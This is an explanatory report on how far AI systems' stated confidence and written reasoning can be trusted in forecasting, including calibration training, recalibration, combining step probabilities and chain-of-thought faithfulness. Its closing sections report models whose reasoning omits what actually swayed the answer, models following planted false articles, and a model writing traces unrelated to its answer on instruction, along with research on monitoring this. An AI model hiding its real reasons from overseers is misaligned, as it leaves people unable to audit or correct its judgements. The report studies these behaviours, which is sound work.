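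The argument holds only if the model never revises its hypothesis, but models sometimes do. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 models and found that training models to reason at length consistently increased self-correction. If a model revises its hypothesis for good reasons, longer reasoning can raise its accuracy along with its confidence.

Some of the conflict also arises because researchers measured different things. Chegini and colleagues mostly used the models' internal probabilities. When they used written confidence instead, reasoning improved results modestly, although written confidence worked worse overall. The interval results are the closest evidence for a memo because they concern written estimates of real quantities in news-based forecasts. More reasoning helped there, but none of the four models came near 90% at any setting.

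### Rewarding calibration during training

When developers train models to reason, they usually give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.3 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so the training favours guessing. The reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so the model does equally well whether it states 30% or 99% confidence in its guess.

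*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a training method that subtracts the Brier score of the model's stated confidence from the usual reward.

| Answer | Usual reward | RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stated 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Right, stated 60% | 1 | 0.84 |
| Wrong, stated 60% | 0 | −0.36 |
| Wrong, stated 100% | 0 | −1 |

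Because the Brier score is proper, a model whose answer has probability *p* of being right does best by stating *p* as its confidence. Its expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

A logarithmic penalty would break this second property, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. A model that states 50% confidence in an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could score zero by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Giving the wrong answer scores higher whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

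Damani and colleagues found that RLCR substantially improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions not seen in training, while ordinary reward training made calibration worse. *CALIBER* (2026) extends the idea by training separate confidence estimates for before and after the reasoning, so users can see how much the reasoning changed the model's stated confidence.

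A model that outputs only a probability has no separate answer to get wrong on purpose, so the logarithmic score is usable again. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five proper scoring rules as rewards for forecasting. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. Of the two "beta" rules in the table, Beta(2,8) puts extra weight on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%.

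| Reward | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.110 | 0.186 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.043 | 0.165 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.168 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.173 | 0.737 |

Four of the five rewards cut the calibration error by about half or more but barely improved discrimination. An investor can expect the same from any system whose developer advertises calibration training. When the system states 75% confidence, that figure will be closer to how often it is right, but the system may be hardly better at telling good mergers from bad ones.

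Differences between the rules are less certain, because Turtel and colleagues trained most of the models only once. They repeated the logarithmic and Brier conditions with three random seeds each. Average AUROC was identical, and the logarithmic reward still had the lower ECE (0.043 against 0.066). A statistical model of the errors suggested that the logarithmic reward produced steadier forecasts and the Brier reward better-informed ones. If that holds elsewhere, the logarithmic reward is better for someone who reads a single run and the Brier reward for someone who averages several. The study covers one model and one set of news questions, and three of its five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software built the questions.

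### Correcting the numbers afterwards

An investor can't retrain a commercial model but can recalibrate its output. The simplest method is to collect past forecasts whose outcomes are known, group them by stated confidence, and replace each confidence level with the share of forecasts in that group that came true. For the model that Sarfati and colleagues tested, a stated confidence of 0.75 would become 0.44.

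Checking whether stated confidence matches accuracy takes more cases than people tend to expect. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a correction for bias in prediction-market prices, based on 178 resolved markets in ten groups. In one group of 33, the prices implied that 25% would come true, and 12% did. That gap is only 1.7 standard errors, and it was the largest of the ten, so it could be due to chance. The paper concludes that 178 markets are too few to establish the bias.

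Recalibration can also miss an error completely. Suppose a system has given 75% to 200 conclusions:

| Type of conclusion | Number | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine company forecasts | 160 | 128 | 80% |
| Merger memos | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| All | 200 | 150 | 75% |

The system is perfectly calibrated overall, so the simple method does not adjust its stated confidence of 75%. But the system is overconfident by 20 points on merger memos, and its underconfidence on other analyses does not help an investor who reads only merger memos.

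Multicalibration requires the numbers to match frequencies within many groups at once, and the groups may overlap. A memo might belong to "mergers", "European companies" and "needs a regulator's approval". A common procedure repeats one step:

1. For every combination of a group and a confidence level, multiply the share of all cases that fall there by the squared gap between confidence and frequency.
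2. Find the combination with the largest result, and replace its confidence with the observed frequency.
3. Stop when every group's remaining error is below a chosen tolerance.

Each replacement lowers the Brier score on the data by exactly the amount calculated for it. In the example, correcting the merger memos to 55% lowers the score by 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008. Correcting the routine forecasts to 80% lowers it by another 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.002, so the score falls from 0.1875 to 0.1775. Unlike simple recalibration, these corrections also add discrimination, because conclusions that were all given 75% are now given either 55% or 80%.

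*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) groups a model's answers by features of the written reasoning as well as by topic. The small model Qwen3-8B answered questions from four general-knowledge benchmarks, and its internal probability that each answer was correct served as the starting confidence. Another model read each reasoning trace, without seeing the question or the correct answer, and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it. These included whether the trace expresses uncertainty, treats several answers as plausible, retracts an earlier claim, or checks a step independently.

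Grouping answers by their reasoning as well as their topic can reveal errors in confidence that an average hides. Among answers about computer security with a corrected confidence of 70–80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%. But where the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. This is a hand-picked group of fewer than 100 answers. Over the full benchmarks, adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0%.

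These gains require only that some feature of the trace's text correlate consistently with errors, even if the trace does not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Fedorova and colleagues also keep the resulting score out of training, so models are not rewarded for gaming it.

### How far a correction carries over

None of the studies in this section tested whether the confidence stated at the end of a memo of several pages matched its accuracy. It is therefore unknown whether a correction learned on short questions works for long analyses. Such corrections do not reliably carry over even from one set of short questions to another.

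Fedorova and colleagues fitted confidence corrections on one benchmark and applied them to another. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, Qwen3-8B's uncorrected confidence had a Brier score of 0.233 (lower is better). A simple correction fitted on MMLU itself reduced the score to 0.137, but the same kind of correction fitted on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, raised it to 0.439. Qwen3-8B got 21% of the PopQA questions right and 83% of the MMLU questions, so the correction fitted on PopQA lowered its confidence far too much on MMLU.

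Only 28.5% of Turtel and colleagues' test questions resolved "yes", as did 40% of Nel's. A correction fitted on such questions might similarly lower a memo's stated confidence of 75% simply because most of the events in those questions didn't happen.

In 11 of 12 transfers between benchmarks, corrections based only on features of the reasoning had a lower Brier score than corrections that also used topics. With only those features, the correction from PopQA gave a Brier score of 0.240 on MMLU, slightly worse than no correction but far better than 0.439. However, all four benchmarks have settled answers. Treating several answers as plausible on a quiz question suggests that the model doesn't know, whereas in a merger analysis it may mean that the system has considered how the deal could fail. An evaluator would need memos whose outcomes are known to tell whether that feature should raise or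 lower the 75%.

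## How confidence in single steps combines into confidence in the conclusion

The merger memo's overall estimate of 75% can be wrong even if all four of its step probabilities are right. An investor can check with a little arithmetic whether the estimate follows from those probabilities.

### Working out the memo's conclusion

The probability of B given A is the share of A cases in which B also happens, or P(A and B) / P(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Repeating this for each further event gives the chain rule:

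P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

Out of 1,000 mergers like the one in the memo, the regulator would clear 800. The financing would hold in 720 of those, the savings would reach their target in 504 of the 720, and the shares would then beat the index in about 302 of the 504. The probability that all four steps hold is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.302.

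That is the chance that the memo's whole story comes true. But the shares can also beat the index without it. In the other 496 mergers the regulator blocks the deal, the financing fails or the savings fall short, and the buyer's shares may still do well for some other reason. The memo gives no probability for this. If it is 45%, the shares beat the index in about 223 of those mergers too, and the total is

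0.504 × 0.6 + 0.496 × 0.45 = 0.526.

The memo's steps therefore support a probability of about 53%. This total depends only moderately on the assumed 45%. Assuming 35% would give a total of 48%, and assuming 55% would give 58%. For the total to reach 75%, the shares would have to beat the index 90% of the time when the plan fails, compared with 60% when it succeeds. The merger's success would then make the shares less likely to beat the index, which is the opposite of the memo's argument.

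Several shortcuts give other answers:

| Shortcut | Result | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four steps | 0.302 | Treats every failure of the plan as a failure of the shares |
| Use the last step alone | 0.60 | Takes the first three steps for granted |
| Average the four steps | 0.75 | Rewards extra steps, even though each one makes the full story less likely |

The average happens to match the memo's stated confidence. Adding a fifth step with a probability of 0.99, such as the buyer holding its annual meeting, would raise the average to 0.80 without strengthening the case for the shares.

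Small errors in the steps also matter. If each of the four probabilities is five points too high, correcting them lowers the chance of the full story from 30% to 23%, and the chance that the shares beat the index from 53% to 49%. Few readers would notice a five-point error in a single step, but here an error of that size in every step changes the recommendation from "buy" to "pass".

### Steps that depend on each other

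The chain rule uses conditional probabilities, which the memo provides ("given clearance"). A system might instead estimate each step's probability on its own and multiply the results. This gives the right answer if the steps are independent, but steps in a business plan rarely are. A strong economy, for example, would make both the financing and the savings more likely.

For two steps with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both succeed is

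*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their successes. If each step has a probability of 0.8 and the correlation is 0.5, the answer is 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.72. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.8 gives 0.64, which is too low because success at one step raises the chance of the other from 0.8 to 0.9.

Steps can also be negatively correlated. A regulator might clear the merger only if the buyer sells the factories where it planned to cut costs, so clearance would make the savings less likely. If two steps each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that both are right can be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on the correlation.

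Lin and colleagues prove that multiplying perfectly calibrated confidences in single steps can give a badly calibrated confidence in the whole task. Their example is a task with two steps, which succeeds only if both steps do. A single toss of a fair coin decides both outcomes. In one version, both steps succeed on heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% in each is perfectly calibrated. The product is 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. In another version, the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails. A confidence of 50% in each step is still perfectly calibrated and the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds.

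The step confidences are identical in both versions, so no formula that uses only those numbers can give the right answer in both.

The proof assumes that if one step fails, the whole task fails and no later step can repair it. This is true by definition for the memo's full story but not for its conclusion, since the shares can beat the index even if a step fails. An investor therefore has to account correctly for how the steps depend on one another, then add the probability that the shares beat the index in some other way.

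The proof also depends on what counts as a successful step. Suppose a step counted as successful only if the task could still succeed afterwards. In the second version of the coin example, the first step would then never succeed, so 50% would no longer be a calibrated confidence for it and the counterexample would no longer work. But judging a step this way requires knowing whether the later steps can still succeed, which is what the evaluator is trying to estimate.

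In longer chains, even weak dependence can matter. Let *p* be a step's overall chance of success, *q* its chance given that every earlier step succeeded, and *R* the chance that every earlier step succeeds. Lin and colleagues show that

*q* − *p* = *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*))√((1 − *R*)/*R*),

where *ρ* is now the correlation between success at this step and success at all the earlier ones. With *p* = 0.8 and a correlation of only 0.1, the gap is 2 percentage points when *R* is 0.8 but 8 points when *R* is 0.2. An evaluator who multiplies the steps' overall success rates makes this error at every step after the first.

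### Chains of four questions

Lin and colleagues tested how much these errors matter in practice. They built chains of four unrelated questions, taken from either a set of school mathematics problems or a trivia quiz, and gave them to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model released in 2024. The model answered all four questions in one conversation (shared context) or each in a separate one, with 150 chains in each condition. A chain counted as successful only if all four answers were correct.

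| Condition | Accuracy per question | Chains with all four right | ECE per question | ECE of multiplied confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, shared context | 78.2% | 42.0% | 0.175 | 0.420 |
| Mathematics, separate | 79.2% | 38.0% | 0.184 | 0.528 |
| Trivia, shared context | 74.0% | 29.3% | 0.159 | 0.361 |
| Trivia, separate | 73.0% | 28.7% | 0.203 | 0.466 |

Multiplying the model's stated confidences more than doubled the calibration error in every condition. The model's average confidence per question was between 0.90 and 0.98, well above its accuracy, and multiplication compounds this overconfidence. For example, four steps with a confidence of 0.95 each multiply to 0.81, while four steps at 0.78 multiply to 0.37.

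In the shared-context mathematics condition, the model got all four questions right in 0.420 of the chains. The accuracies for the four questions multiply to 0.372, which is 0.048 lower because the answers were dependent. The stated confidences multiply to 0.840, which is 0.468 above the product of the accuracies. So overconfidence on single questions raised the estimate about ten times as much as ignoring dependence lowered it.

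A simple statistical model corrected most of the error by predicting a chain's success from five summaries of the stated confidences, such as their average and minimum. It did not account for dependence between steps. On held-out chains, it cut the calibration error to between 0.039 and 0.175. An evaluator with enough memos whose outcomes are known could fit a similar model instead of multiplying the confidences of the steps.

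The experiment can't show how strong dependence is in a memo, because its questions were unrelated. Only the shared-context mathematics condition had a clearly positive correlation between errors (0.089), and one such result among four conditions could be luck. In a merger memo, each step depends on the success of the previous one, and one misjudgement about the economy could affect several steps.

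### Agents that take up to fifty steps

Lin and colleagues also studied AI agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions, each based on what happened before. In one test, the agent answered 300 questions by looking up articles, with at most six steps per question. In the other, it did household tasks in a simulated home, with at most 50 steps per task.

At each step, the agent stated its confidence in its current action and estimated its probability of eventual success. The researchers compared these with a baseline that predicted success from the step number alone. The table shows AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

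| Test and model | Agent's forecast of success | Step confidences multiplied | Step number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up articles, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| Household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Household tasks, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

On the household tasks, the agents' forecasts were much worse than the step number at telling successful runs from failures. Llama's were worse than chance, so the runs it was more confident about were more likely to fail. On the article questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model in the study, clearly beat the baseline, although its probabilities were far too high.

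On the household tasks, the step number is an unusually good predictor of whether a run will succeed, because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue towards the limit. Reaching the fourth step of a memo does not signal trouble in the same way. The result is still worrying, because the agents could have used the step number too and apparently did not. Qwen's forecasts of success were on average 12 percentage points too low in the first ten steps and 42 points too high in the last ten.

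Over those same last steps, Qwen's confidence in its individual actions was 31 points too low. A system can therefore be underconfident about its steps and overconfident about the conclusion they lead to, so an investor who has checked its confidence in one can't assume anything about its confidence in the other.

Dependence between steps was also easier to see in these tasks. Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. If steps were independent, multiplying Qwen's accuracies at each step would give the share of runs with no wrong step. That product was 49.0% by step 20 and 13.9% by step 50, but the actual shares were 62.2% and 27.4%. Some of the difference arises because some tasks are easier than others, but a small positive correlation remained when Qwen repeated the same task.

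The assumption that one failed step makes the whole task fail was also nearly correct. After a first mistake, the agents returned to where they had been in about 60% of runs, but completed the task in only 8–10%. They had usually used up too many steps undoing the mistake.

### Why a detailed story can seem too likely

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) studied how people combine probabilities in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a fictional woman called Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations, and asked people to rank statements about her by probability. Most ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller".

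This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call the error the conjunction fallacy. They argue that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. They tested three groups, one of them doctoral students who had taken several advanced courses in probability and decision theory. On average, every group ranked the combined statement higher.

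The same thing happens with forecasts. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment in which one group judged the chance that two countries would suspend relations, and another judged the chance of both an invasion and a suspension. The second group gave higher probabilities. The two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but an invasion makes a suspension easier to imagine.

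A memo can have the same effect on its reader. On the numbers above, the claim "The regulator clears the merger, the savings arrive and the shares beat the index" has a 30% chance of being true, while "the shares beat the index" has a 53% chance. The longer claim still sounds more convincing because it supplies a reason.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that many such errors disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, has some sympathy with this argument but doesn't think it overturns the original findings. Frequencies are at least an easy way to help a reader. Someone who imagines 1,000 mergers can readily see that the 302 in which the whole story comes true are only some of the 526 or so in which the shares beat the index.

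### Cascaded inference

Juries have a related problem. When a witness says that the defendant was at the scene of the crime, the jury has to decide whether to believe the witness, and then how strongly being at the scene points to guilt. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, call this cascaded inference, because one or more stages of reasoning lie between the evidence and the final question.

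They measure the strength of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Here is an invented example for the merger. The regulator's staff support 90% of the mergers that it clears and 30% of those it blocks, so staff support has a likelihood ratio of 3. The investor knows only that a newspaper has reported such support. The newspaper carries such a report 80% of the time when the support is real and 20% of the time when it isn't. The chance of seeing the report is then

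- 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if the regulator will clear the merger;
- 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 if it will block it.

The ratio is now only 1.95. If the investor started at 50%, confirmed staff support would raise the probability of clearance to 75%, but the newspaper report raises it only to 66%. Doubt about the source moves the estimate back towards 50%, not towards zero, because the regulator may still clear the merger if the report is false. Multiplying the probabilities of a memo's steps and stopping there leaves out that possibility.

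Schum and Martin also found that when people had to combine a large amount of such evidence in their heads, they sometimes counted redundant testimony twice or treated contradictory testimony as support. These inconsistencies did not occur when people judged the detailed steps one at a time. This supports breaking an analysis into steps, though the experiments tested whether people's judgements were consistent, not whether they reached the right verdict. A memo would contain a similar double-counting error if it treated two analysts' notes as separate evidence when both rely on the same unnamed banker.

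### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argues that splitting a claim into many stages tends to make it look too unlikely. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is the forecaster Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Six stages at even odds multiply to less than 2%, and Trump won. According to jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a blogger's reply, Yudkowsky blames three mistakes:

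- People don't raise the later probabilities enough. Anyone who had watched Trump win the first four stages would have changed their mind about his chances in the fifth, but it is hard to change one's mind that far about something merely imagined.
- People forget that there may be other ways to reach the result.
- People prefer middling probabilities, so a sceptic can push any claim towards zero by listing more stages.

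Multiplying the confidence in each step as if the steps were independent can greatly understate confidence in the conclusion. Five steps at 0.8 each multiply to 0.33. If success at the first step should raise confidence in each later one to 0.9, the correct figure is 0.52.

Yudkowsky also used one of jefftk's estimates as an example. In it, jefftk multiplied the chances of getting past each obstacle to cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. He replies that every probability was already conditional on the earlier stages going well, and that he had considered other routes to revival but thought them too unlikely to matter. He also says he was not a motivated sceptic, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up. He concedes that it is hard to adjust far enough when imagining that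 earlier stages succeeded, and that an early version of his list had so many "other" categories that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

His more general defence is that someone guessing at a large, uncertain outcome has little evidence to use, and that listing the steps forces them to think about what could go wrong. He points out that businesses routinely predict how many visitors to a website will become customers by estimating each step in between, and he claims that this works much better than guessing the total. This example favours his method because a business can measure each step on thousands of visitors, which nobody can do for the memo's 0.7 for cost savings.

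*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that adding up alternative routes can cause the opposite error. If an enthusiast lists ten independent ways in which the shares could beat the index without the merger's help, and each has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is 40%. At 10% each, it is 65%. An investor who asks a system for "other routes" should be as suspicious of a long list of them as of a long list of obstacles. Asking for one number for all the cases in which the plan fails, like the 45% above, and comparing it with how often shares in general beat their index is safer.

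In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's AI forecasting system gave a 7% chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, and justified this with a "conjunctive chain of requirements". These included success against hundreds of viruses, approval and production in time, and widespread use. The explanation gave no probability for any requirement, so a reader can't tell whether the system considered that early successes could make later ones more likely. Preseen's system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster 5–10%. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three could have made the same mistake, and nobody will know the answer until 2040.

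People tend to overestimate a story's probability when they judge it as a whole (the conjunction fallacy), and they can underestimate it when they assign a middling probability to each part and multiply (the multiple-stage fallacy). A memo that presents a persuasive story and then gives a probability of 75% is more prone to the first error, and a sceptical memo that lists ten obstacles is more prone to the second. An evaluator can find out which error is the bigger problem for a given system by scoring both the probability stated in each memo and the probability implied by its steps once other routes to the conclusion are included.

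## Whether the written chain shows what produced the conclusion

An investor can see that the memo's 75% doesn't follow from its four step probabilities without knowing where those probabilities came from. Other uses of the written reasoning require it to show what produced the estimate. When the regulator asks for more documents in March, the memo's reason for expecting clearance helps the investor update the 0.8 only if the system's estimate depended on that reason.

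### An argument and a record

A reasoning chain can serve as an argument for a conclusion or as a record of how the system reached it. Suppose the memo argues that the regulator will clear the merger because the two companies sell in different regions. Whether that argument is sound depends on the sales figures and the regulator's past decisions, whatever produced it, just as a lawyer's brief can be sound although a client paid for its conclusion. The chain is an accurate record only if the difference in regions actually led the system to its estimate of 0.8. The system might instead have reacted to a flattering press release, or to the investor's remark that the deal looked good, and added the argument about regions afterwards.

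An accurate record of how the system reached its conclusion matters mainly when the reader cannot check every step. When the memo calls the management "strong enough" to run both businesses, for example, the reader is relying on the system's judgement and needs to know what influenced it. A system that settles on "buy" and then looks for support may also leave out the evidence against buying, which makes the argument look stronger than it is.

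Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, draws a similar distinction for AI accounts of human decisions. An AI could predict decisions correctly and then produce persuasive reasons for them separately, so neither accurate predictions nor plausible reasons show that the reasons are the real ones.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a written chain reports what actually produced the conclusion. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) breaks it into three conditions:

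- Sufficiency: knowing the chain makes the answer more predictable.
- Completeness: the chain contains everything in the prompt that affected the answer.
- Necessity: altering the chain changes the answer.

Reasons that a system adds afterwards can easily meet the sufficiency condition, because they point to the answer, but they fail the necessity condition.

A memo usually comes from a reasoning model, which writes two chains, first a reasoning trace (its working notes) and then the memo itself. Many commercial systems show the reader only a summary of the trace, or none of it. Most research on faithfulness concerns the trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study suggesting that traces may be more faithful than the text models show to users, so results about traces may overstate how faithful memos are.

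### Removing and planting evidence

Sarfati and colleagues ran the test closest to the memo's situation. They used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the small forecasting model whose overconfidence they had measured. It answers questions such as where a court hearing will take place, usually from a prompt containing five news articles.

Researchers removed one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions and ran the model three times on each shortened prompt. They compared its average stated confidence and the wording of its reasoning traces with those from the full prompt, allowing for how much wording normally varies between runs of the same prompt. Removing an article moved the stated confidence by more than five percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the wording changed no more than it normally does between runs. Across all cases, the changes in confidence and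 wording had a rank correlation of only 0.22.

The true share of hidden influence could be higher or lower than 23%. The wording measure counts shared words and character sequences, so a single new sentence could explain a shift in the forecast but barely change the measure. A trace could also change a great deal without giving the reason for the shift. Some of the 460 shifts may be due to chance, because the five-point threshold is fixed and each average covers only three runs. If stated confidence varied between runs with a standard deviation of ten points, two such averages would differ by more than five points over half the time, even with no article removed.

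Sarfati and colleagues also planted false evidence. They had Claude Sonnet write one misleading article for each of 489 questions, then judge whether the forecasting model's reasoning mentioned the article.

| Response to the false article | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Forecast followed it, reasoning mentioned it | 81.2% |
| Forecast resisted it, reasoning mentioned it | 14.7% |
| Forecast followed it, reasoning did not mention it | 2.5% |

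The reasoning didn't mention the false article in 2.9% of the questions where the forecast followed it. The researchers warn that this rate can't be compared with the 23% because the two have different denominators. A mention is also an easy standard to meet, since a trace can name an article without showing how much it affected the forecast.

The model followed the planted false articles on about 84% of the questions and nearly always mentioned them. An investor reading those traces would have had a fairly accurate record of how the model reached its answers, even though the reasoning was bad.

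### How much is settled before the reasoning starts

If a model has chosen its answer before it writes any reasoning, the reasoning can't have produced the answer. Sarfati and colleagues tested this with a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. They forced the model to answer immediately by inserting an empty reasoning block into its output, and compared the results with runs in which it reasoned freely.

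When forced to answer without reasoning, the model gave the same answer it most often gave with reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two sets from Al Jazeera. Its stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, the model gave the correct answer after reasoning 4% of the time and the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

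Matching answers don't prove that the model ignored its reasoning. Someone who recalls a sum and then works it out on paper gets the same answer twice, but the working is still a good reason to believe it. However, a gain of 1.9 points makes it unlikely that the written steps usually decided the forecast. They mostly made the model favour its leading candidate more strongly.

These questions had short answers, often a name or a place. A memo that calculates a share price from several years of cash flows may depend much more on its written steps, because a model can't easily do all that arithmetic at once. The memo's assessment of the management could still be settled before any steps are written.

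### Reading the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that estimates something about a model's state from its activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. A simple probe averages the activations over the text, multiplies each average by a learned weight, and adds the results and a constant. It then converts the total *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). Researchers train the probe on many answers that they have already marked right or wrong, without changing the model.

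Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a forecast would prove correct, and compared them with the models' stated confidence.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The probes were much better calibrated. Their advantage in discrimination is less certain, because some traces contained a draft answer or probability that the probes could detect. When the researchers removed those traces, the advantage held for GLM-4.5-Air but could have been due to chance for GLM-4.7-Flash.

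The comparison also favours the probes because the researchers fitted them to known outcomes but left the stated confidence uncorrected. In a separate mathematics test, they corrected the stated confidence of a model trained for calibration, and the corrected confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe (an expected calibration error of 0.125 against 0.143). Ordinary recalibration is therefore also worth trying when there are enough resolved forecasts to train a probe.

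Sarfati and colleagues call their probes "lie detectors" because the probe's estimate moved when the forecast did, with a rank correlation of 0.57. That figure pools the removal and planting tests, while the 0.22 for the text covers removal only. Also, the probe and the stated confidence both estimate the chance that the answer is right, while the text measure records any change of wording. The gap between 0.57 and 0.22 therefore overstates how much more a probe reveals than careful reading would.

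In the 107 cases where the forecast changed but the written reasoning didn't, the probe's output moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. This suggests that the model's internal state reflected something missing from the text. But the probe doesn't identify which article was responsible. The researchers knew which article it was because they had removed it, and they could already see the effect in the stated confidence.

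Most investors can't use probes anyway, because they require access to a model's internals, which commercial developers rarely give, and thousands of answers with known outcomes. The evidence comes from fairly small open models. The researchers work for Goodfire, whose AI agent platform ran the experiments under human review, and Eternis, which built the forecaster. *ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined a similar internal estimate with an LLM judge's view of whether each reasoning step was supported. This method improved AUROC by an average of 3.1% in relative terms over rival methods, but it has the same requirements.

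### What developers report about larger models

Early studies found that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that reordering the options in a multiple-choice question could change a model's answer, and that the model then gave logical-sounding reasons that didn't mention the reordering. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that the reasoning models Chen and others tested in 2025 mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

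*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. It also cites evidence of "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. The small accuracy gain in Sarfati and colleagues' experiment suggests that reasoning on short forecasting questions is often performative.

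Developers mostly measure monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict facts about a model's behaviour from what they can see. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had an LLM grade the traces of several frontier models for legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). The traces scored highly on both measures when the models worked on difficult benchmarks. But a persuasive, inaccurate trace would also score highly, because the measures come closer to testing whether a trace works as an argument than whether it accurately records how the model reached its output.

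OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested the written chain more directly. In some of its 24 test environments, the researchers made a change, such as adding a hint, and asked a second model whether the change had influenced the answer. They found most frontier reasoning models "fairly monitorable". Longer traces were more informative, and reading the trace worked much better than reading only the model's actions and final output. But monitorability was very low on one task about whether models go along with a user's views.

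Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a substantial fall in monitorability for Astra, its new flagship model, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the fall came from shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly so. Much of the gap closed when the researchers compared traces of similar length, except in two environments. In one of these, a set of health questions labelled "Patient Opinion", the researchers' change shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of that change.

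An investor who has told a system that the merger looks promising could face the same problem. But the final text may reveal more than the trace, since Astra's final answers to the "Patient Opinion" questions mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did.

OpenAI also found that Astra can follow instructions about how to write its trace. It did so 60.9% of the time with traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 16.1% for Sol. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the history question it had been asked. It wrote about a sunlit desk and a mug, then answered correctly. The trace had nothing to do with the answer, although the question may have needed only recall. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning in unrelated text when a task requires written reasoning.

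Future models may need fewer written steps. Several AI safety experts told Fortune they were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that repeats internal computation before producing text (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026). They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning traces.

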